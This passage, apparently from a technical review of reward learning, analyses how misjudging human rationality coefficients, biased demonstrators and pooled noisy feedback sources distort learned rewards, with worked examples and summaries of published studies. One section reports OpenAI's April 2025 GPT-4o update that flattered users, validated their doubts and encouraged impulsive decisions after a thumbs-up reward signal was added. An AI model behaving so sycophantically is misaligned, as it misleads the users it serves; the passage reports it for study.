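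Later the robot has to decide for itself, and this time the detour takes longer, which carries a known penalty of 1. It takes the detour if 3 times the probability that the owner cares is more than 1.

| β̂ | Probability that the owner cares | Estimated value of sparing the rug | Robot's route | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 1.8 | Around | 0 |
| 0.46 | 72% | 2.2 | Around | 0 |
| 1 | 56% | 1.7 | Around | 0 |
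| 2 | 7% | 0.2 | Over | 2 |

Dividing the right β̂ by more than four makes the estimated value less accurate but doesn't change the route. Multiplying it by about four sends the robot over the rug, because at β̂ = 2 the learner assigns almost no probability to an owner who cares answering wrongly. The four correct answers can't offset this, since each can at most double the odds that the owner cares.

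More data would eventually help, since Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact when demonstrations are unlimited. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result. The damage in the gridworld occurs with only five pieces of feedback, but it still matters because people rarely give a household robot thousands of answers.

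Ghosal and colleagues support the asymmetry with three propositions. Each is sensible in direction but stronger than what its proof establishes.

The first is that if a person never errs, the true reward is a best fit to their feedback at any β̂, which would make a low β̂ harmless with a careful person. The proof is right that the chosen option has the highest true reward in the choice set, but it omits the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, which also depends on the reward. If two options' true rewards differ by 1 and the person picks the better one, then at β̂ = 1 the true reward gives this choice a probability of 73%. A candidate reward that exaggerates the gap to 3 gives it 95%, so it fits better. An exaggerated gap also fits better at every other finite β̂ above zero.

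The proposition still fails when rewards are restricted to a fixed size. Suppose a red tile is worth 0.6 and a blue tile 0.8, which makes a vector of length 1. The learner asks equally often whether the person would like an extra red tile or an extra blue one, each as a separate yes-or-no question, and an error-free person always says yes. The best-fitting vector of length 1 then values both colours at 0.71, however many times the learner asks. The proof shows only that, under the true reward, an error-free person's choice is always at least as probable as any other option. The true reward therefore never fits the choices terribly, but another reward may fit them better.

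According to the second proposition, the learner becomes more confident as β̂ increases, but the proof covers only the two extremes. At β̂ = 0 the feedback changes nothing, and as β̂ goes to infinity the learner rules out every reward under which the choice was not the best. In between, confidence can rise and then fall. Suppose the learner is unsure whether the gap between two options is 1 or 3, and the person picks the better one. The probability of the larger gap is 50% at β̂ = 0, 57% at β̂ = 1 and 50% again at β̂ = 5, because by then the choice is almost certain under both gaps. In the original rug example, where the two candidate rewards disagree about which path is better, confidence does rise steadily with β̂.

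According to the third proposition, if the person picks an option that isn't the best, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β̂ increases. The proof gives only an upper bound that falls exponentially. With two options the likelihood always falls as β̂ increases, but with more options it can rise first. This happens, for example, if there are 100 paths and the best is worth 1, the person picks one worth 0.9, and the other 98 are worth 0.

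| β̂ | Probability of the person's choice under the true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 7 | 31% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.7% |

The person made only a small mistake, but a learner with a β̂ near zero gives almost no weight to how good the choice was. The likelihood of the true reward peaks at the β̂ that calibration would have found from this one choice. So for feedback with a large choice set, the lowest β̂ isn't always the safest. The proposition also leaves out the likelihoods of rival rewards, and the likelihood of the true reward matters only in comparison with them.

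So the argument for erring on the low side depends more on the simulations than on the proofs. The simulations are good evidence for this gridworld, where the learner sees five pieces of feedback and only needs to behave well.

### People who are biased as well as noisy

The simulated people so far follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, so the right β̂ describes them perfectly. Real people also make systematic mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, had simulated biases by altering the equation a perfect planner would solve, one part at a time. They found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the feedback and keeping the prior. But their learner assumed β = 10 throughout, which treats people as close to error-free, so part of the damage may have come from the learner's overconfidence.

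Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a fitted β̂ would do better. For three of these biases, they gave each simulated person Boltzmann noise with β = 1 in addition to the bias. Default therefore used the right β for the noise but did not model the bias. Oracle this time used the exact bias.

| Bias | How the simulated person plans | Regret of Fitted compared with Default, on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
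| Myopia | Gives too little weight to future reward | Lower |
| Extremal | Judges a path by its most intense moment more than by its total | Lower |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overrates or underrates the chance of good outcomes | About the same |

With myopia and extremal bias both set to 0.5, regret was 0.37 for Default, 0.11 for Fitted and 0.05 for Oracle. The standard errors are around 0.1, so Fitted clearly improved on Default, but the gap between Fitted and Oracle could be due to chance. In other settings, Oracle often did much better than Fitted.

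Fitting seems to help mostly by making the learner's inferences less confident. A myopic person misses good long-term options, and a learner that measures long-run value treats these misses as noise, so β̂ comes out lower. Ghosal and colleagues also found that lowering the value Default assumes from 1 to 0.5 narrowed its gap with Fitted on myopic demonstrations, while raising it to 5 widened the gap. A lower guess would therefore have captured some of the benefit without calibration.

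To find out why optimism was different, they computed the β̂ that best matches each biased policy, assuming unlimited demonstrations. For myopia, this β̂ was nearly the same whatever the reward, so a value learned on the calibration rewards carries over to a new one. For optimism it varied much more. They also measured how closely Boltzmann behaviour under any candidate reward could imitate the biased person. It imitated the myopic person well under some rewards, but no reward brought it close to the strongest settings of optimism and pessimism. An optimist repeatedly takes the same kind of bad gamble, and random error doesn't produce that pattern at any level.

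A stable β̂ and a close fit don't guarantee success. With extreme myopia, where each step into the future counts a tenth as much as the one before, β̂ was stable and the fit was close, but Fitted still did worse than Oracle because every candidate reward fitted about equally well. This may be because someone who looks only at the next tile sees little difference between the options. Two tiles differ in value by at most 1.4, so with β = 1 this person acts almost at random, and a low β̂ reproduces near-random behaviour under any reward. The extremal bias showed the same pattern. Fitting did well at the settings where some candidate rewards fitted better than others, and poorly where they all fitted about equally well.

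Theory suggests that no choice of β̂ could fully repair these biases. Skalse and Abate show that with unlimited data the Boltzmann model still recovers the best behaviour if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other. A bias that makes the person take a worse action most often breaks this condition. They also show that the learner can't be sure of recovering the best behaviour if it is wrong about how much the person discounts the future, as with myopia, or about how the person thinks the world works, as with optimism. This result is about recovering the best behaviour exactly, though, and they expect small errors of either kind to do little harm, which may be why fitting β̂ helps with moderate myopia.

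Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a similarly mixed conclusion about errors in the human model generally. They construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward, but also find reasonable conditions under which the reward error grows only in proportion to the model error.

Modelling the bias can do better than any β̂. Chan and colleagues found that in many cases a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength beat one that assumed plain noise. Bias can also help reveal the reward. In their driving simulator, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four candidate rewards, so the learner found out almost nothing about the reward by watching. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only when speed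 mattered enough to them. A learner that knew about the short horizon could use this to narrow down the reward.

The type of feedback also affects how much a bias matters. Someone who is too optimistic about whether the robot will slip plans bad demonstrations, but their optimism has no effect when they compare two paths the robot has already taken. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated myopic comparisons and stops. Fitting substantially reduced regret for comparisons over the range where Oracle could learn the reward, but made only a slight, non-significant difference for stops.

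### Which type of feedback to ask for

If the learner can choose what to ask, β̂ affects which questions the learner asks as well as how it interprets the answers. Ghosal and colleagues had the learner ask the question with the highest expected information gain. To calculate this, the learner computes how far each possible answer would shift its posterior, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). It then averages these shifts, weighted by how likely each answer is.

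In the simulations by Jeon and colleagues, where people never erred, demonstrations were the best type of feedback to request at first. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit of information. But when Ghosal and colleagues gave all three feedback types the same β, demonstrations were the most informative only when β was high enough to represent fairly rational people. At low β, comparisons were better.

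Suppose 100 paths cross a room, and only two of them reveal much about how the owner feels about the rug. An owner with a β near zero picks a path almost at random, so a demonstration will be one of those two only about 2% of the time. A comparison can show the owner just those two, so the answer will always be about the rug, even though it is noisy. Ghosal and colleagues analyze this effect in a toy problem with many cautious options and a few extreme ones. Comparisons work better there until β reaches about 1, and demonstrations work better above that. Comparisons are less useful in this problem when the reward could vary in many respects, because the learner may ask about one the owner doesn't care about.

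The most informative type of feedback also depends on how much feedback there is. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looked at error-free feedback, the limit of infinite β. With five queries, demonstrations narrowed down the reward the most and stops the least. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed it down the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops, because comparisons can cover every pair of paths, including paths that nobody would demonstrate. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons makes sense for careful people. If someone demonstrates badly, the learner may do better without the demonstrations.

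Ghosal and colleagues then tested the two uses of β̂, choosing questions and interpreting answers, separately. In one experiment the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and the default was 1 for all three. They gave the learner either the correct or the default coefficients for each use, independently. Correct values made a bigger difference in choosing questions, because the learner needs to know that comparisons are the reliable type. Once it asks for comparisons, interpreting the answers with β̂ = 1 only underestimates the person's reliability, which does little harm.

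The results changed when the default coefficient was too high. With true values of 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and a default of 10, the learner already chose good questions with the wrong coefficients, mostly requesting demonstrations. But the coefficient it used to interpret those demonstrations was ten times too high, so correct values helped more with interpreting answers than with choosing questions. In another run, where the default was again too high for every type but comparisons were the most reliable, the learner needed correct values both to choose questions and to interpret answers.

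### Seven people and a slippery robot

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on seven people, aged 21 to 58, using the same kind of grid. Each participant saw five reward functions in turn and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The learner fitted β̂ on four of the rewards and tried to infer the fifth. Holding out each reward once for each participant gave 35 trials. The study did not include stop commands.

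Fitted had lower regret than Default on demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the difference was clearest when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant on comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because participants answered almost perfectly and β̂ = 1 was at worst too low.

This agrees with the simulations, but the experimenters had built the difference between the feedback types into the task. In demonstrations, the robot moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction unless the participant pressed another key. In comparisons, participants had as long as they liked and saw how many steps each path spent on each colour, so they could work out the answer by arithmetic. The study therefore shows that fitting helps when one feedback type is much harder than another, but not how much feedback types differ in ordinary use.

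The p-values probably overstate the evidence as well. The analysis appears to treat the 35 trials as independent, but each participant contributed five, and someone who makes many mistakes in one trial is likely to make many in the others. All the participants were also pursuing rewards they had just read off a screen, so it remains untested whether someone's β for assigned tile values is the same as their β for things they care about.

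### Six feedback types, noise and averaging

Ghosal and colleagues could compute every posterior exactly because they had only 1,000 candidate rewards. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, moved to neural networks and harder tasks: six simulated walking, running or swimming robots, a robot arm and three driving scenarios. All the feedback is simulated. It comes in six types:

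| Type | What the simulated person provides |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip of up to 50 steps |
| Comparison | Which of two clips is better |
| Demonstration | A clip of expert behaviour |
| Correction | A better version of a clip the robot has produced |
| Description | A reward value for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups is better |

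They trained a separate reward model for each feedback type, using 10,000 clips or groups per model, and then trained a robot on the learned reward. With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best on the swimming robot. Ordinary comparisons, the standard choice in RLHF, had no consistent advantage. Descriptions may be hard to get from real people, however, because they would have to assign a number to an averaged cluster of joint angles and movements.

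Metz and colleagues then added noise and called its level β, so in their paper a higher β means a less reliable source. For ratings and descriptions, they added random errors to the scores. For comparisons, they added errors to the underlying rewards and switched the answer if the order changed, so answers switched most often for clips of similar quality. For demonstrations, they disturbed the recorded positions and actions without running the robot again.

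Noise reduced the correlation between the learned and true rewards most for ratings and comparisons, and less for descriptions. Demonstrations had a low correlation to begin with and lost little. The trained robots' performance was often surprisingly robust to noise, and moderate noise sometimes improved it, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between clips.

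These results don't establish which feedback type is the most reliable. At a noise level of 0.5, errors in ratings have a standard deviation of 5 points on a 10-point scale (less once ratings are cut off at the ends of the scale), while errors in demonstrations have a standard deviation of half the normal variation in the robot's movements. There is no reason to think real people's errors follow those proportions. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise model is simple and recommend measuring how people err with each feedback type. A calibration like the one Ghosal and colleagues used would be one way to do this.

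The accuracy of the learned reward was also a poor predictor of the robot's performance. On the Ant robot, the learned rewards correlated well with the true reward, but the robot performed badly. On the Humanoid, the correlation was lower, but the robot came close to expert performance. A source may therefore look unreliable when judged by reward accuracy but still be useful for training the robot, or the reverse.

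Metz and colleagues combined the feedback types by rescaling the outputs of the six reward models to a common mean and spread, then averaging them. In a second version, they weighted each model by 1/σ, where σ is the disagreement among four overlapping sub-networks within that model. A type therefore counts for more in situations where its sub-networks agree.

The combination matched the best single type on the HalfCheetah running robot, but on the Walker2d robot it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse. Metz and colleagues report no consistent benefit from the weights and suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated. A more basic problem is that disagreement among sub-networks measures how consistent the model's predictions are, not how often the source is wrong. If annotators consistently prefer the wrong behaviour, all four sub-networks can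 learn the same mistake and agree. Metz and colleagues also don't report combining types with different noise levels, so it remains unclear whether weighting by reliability would help.

Rescaling can also amplify noise. If a model has learned almost nothing from very noisy feedback, its outputs may barely vary, and rescaling stretches them to the same spread as the other models' outputs. Baur and colleagues, who include Metz, later criticised training separate models and combining them afterwards, because the learner then has to reconcile the models' scales and uncertainties. Their method instead fits one shared reward to all the feedback, with a likelihood for each type and no hand-set weights on the types. But the likelihoods for comparisons and demonstrations still contain a β, which has much the same effect as a weight.

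The best sign that weighting could help comes from preliminary trials by Metz and colleagues on a HalfCheetah robot. Corrections were the weakest of the five feedback types they tried there. Every pair of types that left out corrections did better than either of its members alone, and combinations of three also improved markedly without them. Leaving out a type amounts to giving it a weight of zero. But they knew corrections were the weakest only because they could score the robots against the true reward.

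## How the noisiest source can dominate the combined estimate

In principle, a learner should never have to drop its weakest source, because the Boltzmann model already discounts noisy answers. Suppose two candidate rewards put the gap between two options at +1 and −1. If the learner has the right coefficient β for a source, each answer from that source shifts the log-odds between the two rewards by β, either towards the truth or away from it. The average shift towards the truth is β · (2σ(β) − 1), which is about β²/2 when β is small, so halving a small β cuts the average shift to about a quarter.

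A noisy source can outweigh a good one if it gives enough answers, but by then its answers taken together are almost certainly right. If a noisy source outweighs a better one and is wrong, the learner has usually misjudged the noisy source's coefficient or wrongly treated its answers as independent evidence about the reward.

### A specialist and a crowd

Suppose the gap is +1 under the true reward and −1 under a false one. A specialist with β = 2 gives ten answers and gets nine right. A crowd with β = 0.1, whose members are right 52.5% of the time, gives 400 answers. The specialist has eight more right answers than wrong ones. The crowd averages 20 more right answers than wrong ones, but the standard deviation of that difference is also 20, so the wrong answers sometimes outnumber the right ones.

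In an unlucky draw, the crowd might get 190 right and 210 wrong, a surplus of −20. With the correct coefficients, the log-odds for the true reward are 2 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = +14. With β̂ = 1 for everybody, they are 8 − 20 = −12. The learner puts almost all its probability on the true reward in the first case and on the wrong reward in the second.

With the correct coefficients, the crowd could overturn the specialist only if its surplus fell below −160, which is nine standard deviations below its average. With β̂ = 1 for everybody, the surplus only has to fall below −8, which happens about 8% of the time. In most other draws the crowd agrees with the specialist and makes the learner more confident, so a developer could test this system many times without noticing the fault.

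The outcome depends on the ratio of the two coefficients. On the unlucky draw, the crowd outweighs the specialist if its β̂ is more than 0.4 times the specialist's. The true ratio is 0.05, so the learner would have to overestimate it by a factor of eight. A shared default can easily cause an error that large. In the gridworld run where Ghosal and colleagues set too high a default for every feedback type, the default inflated the weight of stop commands relative to demonstrations by a factor of ten. The learner in that run chose its own questions and mostly asked for demonstrations, so stop commands had little chance to dominate the estimate. A learner that has to use whatever feedback arrives doesn't have this protection.

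### Why guessing low is not always safe

Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when β is uncertain. With several sources, the effect depends on which source's β the learner lowers.

| Assumed coefficients | β̂, specialist | β̂, crowd | Log-odds for the truth on the unlucky draw | How often the crowd overturns the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0.1 | +14 | Almost never |
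| Both divided by ten | 0.2 | 0.01 | +1.4 | Almost never |
| Only the specialist's divided by ten | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 4% |
| One value for everybody | 1 | 1 | −12 | 8% |

Dividing both coefficients by ten doesn't change their relative weights. The learner still favours the true reward, but its confidence falls to 80%. The prior also gains influence: a prior of 5 to 1 against the truth would outweigh the evidence, whereas with the correct coefficients it would hardly matter. Lowering every β̂ in proportion also requires already knowing their ratios, which are the hard part to estimate.

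In the third row, neither coefficient is too high, but lowering only the specialist's β̂ lets the crowd dominate the estimate on the unlucky draw. A cautious learner could easily make this mistake, because the specialist has given ten answers and the crowd 400. Any rule that reduces a source's coefficient when it has less data will reduce the specialist's most.

Lowering only the crowd's β̂ is much safer. Even setting it to zero loses the learner just 2 units of log-odds on average, out of about 18. So the advice still works if the learner applies it to the source it has reason to think is noisy.

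### Volume and shared mistakes

If the members of a crowd err independently, the crowd eventually does less damage as it grows, even when the learner trusts them far too much. Its members are slightly better than chance, so the majority's answer is right when the crowd is large enough.

Shared errors reverse this. Suppose the wording of a question raises or lowers the whole crowd's accuracy together, and that accuracy across questions follows a bell curve with a mean of 52.5% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A coefficient of 0.1 still matches the crowd's average accuracy. But on 31% of questions, most of the crowd leans towards the wrong answer, and asking more people makes a wrong majority more likely.

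The table gives the chance that the crowd overturns the specialist's nine right answers out of ten.

| Crowd answers | Independent errors, β̂ = 1 for everybody | Shared errors, correct average coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 160 | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| 400 | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1,600 | 1.4% | 7% |
| 4,000 | Under 0.1% | 19% |
| 40,000 | Under 0.1% | 30% |

A large number of answers is therefore dangerous mainly when the answers share a cause. Using the correct average coefficient keeps a few hundred such answers from outweighing the specialist, but not thousands.

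### One demonstration, many actions

A single demonstration can have the same effect. Ghosal and colleagues' likelihood for demonstrations treats each action as a separate choice, but someone who has decided to walk over the rug will take a series of steps that follow from that decision.

In an extreme case, a demonstrator makes 20 moves, and at each one the two candidate rewards put the gap at +1 and −1. The demonstrator gets every move right in 73% of demonstrations and every move wrong in the other 27%. Since 73% of single actions are right, calibrating on them gives β̂ = 1. A wrong demonstration then shifts the log-odds by −20, which outweighs the +16 from the specialist's ten answers at the correct β̂ of 2. This happens 27% of the time, even though both coefficients match the accuracy of single answers and actions.

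The demonstration should have shifted the log-odds by only 1, since demonstrations like it are right 73% of the time. The learner would get this shift if it treated the demonstration as one choice between two routes. The routes' total rewards differ by 20, so calibration would give β̂ = 0.05, and the shift would be 0.05 × 20 = 1.

A real demonstration amounts to somewhere between one and 20 separate choices. In the user study by Ghosal and colleagues, a half-second lapse at the sliding robot's controls would count as three choices in the likelihood. Their calibration could partly compensate by lowering β̂, but that would also give less weight to the moves people made deliberately.

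*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) addresses the dependence directly. It argues that the Boltzmann model misses systematic links between a person's actions over time, and replaces it with a probability distribution over whole policies. Each action updates a belief about which policy the person is following, so later actions that fit the same policy are assigned higher probability. The method is used to predict how people will play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, when the reward is already known, so this doesn't show how much the method would improve reward learning.

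### Coefficients that run away

Estimating a separate β for each person ought to expose the crowd as noisy. With few answers per person, it can do the opposite.

Suppose the crowd is 100 people who give four answers each. If all four of someone's answers agree with the learner's current estimate, their best-fitting β̂ is infinite, as it is after a perfect score in calibration. Near-random answers produce such runs quite often. On the unlucky draw, we expect about five people to get all four answers right and about eight to get all four wrong.

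A learner that starts from a simple count of answers picks the false reward, which has 211 answers to the true reward's 199. The eight people who got everything wrong then appear to be always right. The specialist disagrees with the estimate nine times out of ten and gets a β̂ of zero, the same as a spammer. If the learner allows negative coefficients, it gives the specialist −2.2 and counts those nine correct answers as strong evidence for the false reward. The next round of estimation therefore picks the false reward again.

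A better starting point wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the learner refits every coefficient under each of the two rewards, choosing the best value that is zero or above. The specialist's evidence for the true reward drops from 16 to 3.7, because under the false reward the learner can treat the specialist as a spammer. For a typical split of the answers, the crowd's evidence for the false reward grows from 2 to about 9.6, because even a short run of agreement gives a crowd member a high β̂. The false reward then wins by about 5.9. Over all possible draws, the crowd outweighs the specialist about 10% of the time, slightly more often than when the learner used one constant for everybody.

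Shejole and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of 500 workers, with coefficients between 0 and 1, comparing 100 items. They varied the total number of comparisons from 2,000, or four per worker, to 100,000. When comparisons were scarce, methods that estimated each worker's reliability ranked the items less accurately than methods that ignored it. They attribute this to the number of parameters the methods had to estimate from so little data. The result reversed when many of the workers answered backwards, because ignoring reliability then harms accuracy much more.

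### A consistent source that follows the wrong reward

The estimated coefficient β̂ measures how closely a source's choices follow some reward. If that reward isn't the true one, a very consistent source can have a high β̂ and still mislead the learner.

Suppose the 400 answers come from users who pick the more agreeable of two replies 88% of the time. On the calibration questions, the agreeable reply is also the better one, so these users get β̂ = 2, the same as the specialist. On the question at hand, the agreeable reply is worse, and the users' answers contribute about −609 to the log-odds, against the specialist's +16. Even a β̂ of 0.1 would give −30. No positive coefficient is right here, because the users usually pick the worse reply.

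Calibration on more varied questions could reveal this. Without known answers, the learner measures each source's reliability by how well it agrees with the learner's own reward estimate, which the users' 400 consistent answers largely determine. It would therefore rate the users as reliable and the specialist as erratic.

Something similar may have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o caused it to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The company began withdrawing the update three days after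 releasing it.

The decision to release the update followed a similar pattern. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave the users' view more weight. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward signal, so they were unlikely to reveal that signal's bias.

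This is evidence that adding a plausible source can weaken a better one, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI gives no weights for its reward signals and calls its assessment early. It says that improvements to memory and fresher data may also have contributed, though each change had looked beneficial on its own.

### What theory says about wrong models of people

With unlimited demonstrations from one source, a wrong β does not change the ranking of policies, because it rescales every gap by the same factor. Skalse and Abate's theorem holds even if β depends on the person's reward function, as long as β is the same in every situation.

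Pooling breaks this condition because, when a learner assumes one β̂ for everybody, the specialist and crowd answers together look like those of a single person whose β changes from question to question. Suppose two matters are equally important, each with a true gap of 1. Only the specialist answers questions about the first, while questions about the second get 40 crowd answers for every specialist answer. With unlimited answers and β̂ = 1 for everybody, the learner estimates the first gap at 2 and the second at 0.13. It gets both preferences the right way round, but the crowd's answers shrink the second gap so much that the first matter appears about 15 times as important.

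The distortion does harm when the system has to trade one matter against the other, as it may in a new setting. New settings are risky even without the distortion. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee that a learned reward will still lead to the best behaviour when actions have different consequences than they did during learning, even if the model of the person is correct.

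Errors other than a wrong β are harder to bound. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for a wide class of models, any error about how much a person discounts the future, however small, can leave the learned reward far from the true one. Skalse and Abate had earlier expected small errors of this kind to do little harm, but left the question open.

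Hong, Bhatia and Dragan seem to find the opposite, since their bound on the reward error caused by a wrong discount is proportional to the error in the discount. But they assume that the data single out one reward, while the 2024 result applies to models under which the data cannot distinguish some rewards. For example, one reward may differ from another by a bonus that is given for entering a situation and taken back on leaving. Such a bonus cancels out exactly only at the discount the learner assumes. Whether a small error in the discount matters therefore depends on how many rewards the data leave possible.

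The pessimistic theorem by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan concerns continuous actions, such as how hard to fire a thruster. For any data set and any assumed model, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely, yet the learner infers a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived because it makes the person extremely likely to take exactly the actions in the data set, but only under certain rewards. In their worked example, it multiplies the weight on a tiny window around the observed action by a billion. A wrong β isn't an error of this kind, because Boltzmann choice probabilities change smoothly with the reward.

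Their optimistic theorem rules out such jumps if the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters vary. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model.

This guarantee is much weaker when comparisons come from a noisy source. The curvature is β² · σ(βg) · (1 − σ(βg)), where g is the reward gap. If gaps lie between −1 and 1, the multiplier 2/c is about 5 for the specialist and about 800 for the crowd. For the same mismatch between model and behaviour, the upper limit on reward error is therefore far higher with the crowd's data, though the actual error may be much smaller.

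The experiments by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan support the optimistic view. In gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the learned reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. As the learner's model moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the reward error fell steadily. But each experiment had only one unknown number to learn, such as the position of the landing pad. The researchers also trained a single imitation policy on all ten people's flights, so the learner never had to estimate how reliable each person was.

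### What might keep a noisy source in check

A prior on β keeps the coefficients from growing without bound. Shejole and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which adds a constant to the denominator of each worker's update. In the running example, someone with four lucky answers then gets a β̂ of 1.04 instead of infinity. But the prior also lowers the specialist's β̂ from 2.2 to 1.24, so the learner gives an answer from the lucky person almost as much weight as one from the specialist.

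Accuracy changed little when they varied the width of this prior. It was slightly better with a moderately loose prior, and they say that removing the prior can cause overfitting. These results are modest evidence about whether a noisy source can dominate, because their real data sets average 61 and 19 answers per worker, which is enough to constrain most coefficients. The test also measured the accuracy of the whole ranking without checking whether a few workers determined it. They also used the prior in the simulations with scarce data, where their method still did worse than methods that ignored reliability.

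Shrinkage towards a group average should work better if the learner knows who belongs to the group. Suppose the learner gives all 100 crowd members one shared coefficient, the limit of strong shrinkage, and again refits that coefficient for each candidate reward. The crowd's evidence for the false reward falls from 9.6 to 0.5, and the true reward wins with a probability of 96%. The learner loses this advantage if it puts the specialist in the same group. Shejole and colleagues shrink towards zero, so their results don't test shrinkage towards a group average.

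Caps are cruder. A ceiling on β̂ prevents infinite values, but when the coefficients are accurate, it limits the most reliable source first. It also doesn't correct wrong ratios. If the learner assumes 1 for everybody, a ceiling of 0.5 changes the log-odds from −12 to −6, so the estimate still follows the crowd. Limiting each source's total contribution gives more protection. With a limit of 5, the specialist contributes +5 and the crowd −5, so the combined log-odds are 0 instead of strongly favoring the wrong answer. Shejole and colleagues assume coefficients between −1 and 1 in their convergence proof, but their experiments vary the width of the prior, not this limit. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers also acts somewhat like a cap, but they didn't test it separately.

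Another approach is to stop multiplying the evidence when sources conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Each source strongly supports a different reward, so at least one model of Alice must be wrong, and every candidate reward is very unlikely given one source or the other. Multiplying the probabilities from the two sources and rescaling the tiny products to add up to 1 can produce a confident but meaningless answer.

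Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts from the reward learned from each source and mixes the behaviour those rewards lead to:

1. Pick a random proportion, say 30%.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours, with about 30% from an agent that pursues the first reward and the rest from one that pursues the second.
3. Find the single reward that best explains the whole set.
4. Repeat, and treat the resulting collection of rewards as the learner's belief.

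Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in a toy kitchen environment, where an agent can turn flour into dough and dough into either cake or toast. One reward function gave toast a value of 1, and the other gave cake a value between 0.01 and 0.7. The sensible course was to make dough, which could become either, and then wait for more information. Of the seven methods they compared, MIRD and a variant of it were the least likely to let the toast reward overwhelm the cake reward, although agents using them occasionally did nothing.

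They also prove that following any reward in the resulting collection is no worse than following the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee is useful when nobody knows which source is wrong. The method would be wasteful for the specialist and the crowd, because by default it gives both sources equal influence.

Leaving out one source at a time shows which source the result depends on. With β̂ = 1 for everybody, removing the crowd changes the log-odds from −12 to +8, so the crowd decides the outcome. With the correct coefficients, removing the specialist changes them from +14 to −2, but in that case the specialist should decide the outcome. Both removals reverse the sign, so the test doesn't show whether a source should have that much influence. Metz and colleagues got better results by leaving out corrections, but they could check each combination against the true reward.

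The test shows where calibration is worth the effort. If the crowd determines the outcome, the developer can give it 40 questions with known answers and the same reward gap. A source with β = 1 would get about 73% of them right and the crowd about 52.5%, a difference of more than 2.5 standard errors. That is usually enough to show that β̂ = 1 is much too high, provided the crowd is no more biased on the real questions than on the test questions.

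## 2022 to 2026: deciding which person to ask

A learner that can choose who answers each question can avoid unreliable people instead of correcting for them afterwards. Most systems that learn from human comparisons don't make this choice. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023) that several well-known language-model projects treated all their feedback as coming from one person, even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Since 2022, researchers have developed ways to pick the person, whom they usually call a teacher. A less rational teacher is sometimes more informative than the one with the highest β, who would be the obvious choice.

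### Teachers with specialities

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on the question as well as the person. Each of their four simulated teachers has a speciality, a range of situations in which the teacher's β is high. Outside that range, β falls along a bell curve. Some comparisons lie between specialities, and no teacher judges those well.

The tests used PEBBLE, an algorithm that trains simulated robots from comparisons. The two tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final score, out of 1,000, over five runs.

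| Teacher | Clips to compare | Cart and pole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Those the learner is unsure about | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β for the question | Those the learner is unsure about | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β for the question | Similar to each other | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β for the question | A mix of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the most rational teacher made a large difference on the walker. On the cart and pole, the gain of 360 points has a standard error of about 210, so it could be due to chance, although Daniels-Koch and Freedman call it significant. Picking similar clips keeps questions within one speciality but also tends to produce uninformative ones, which may be why it lowered the score on the cart and pole.

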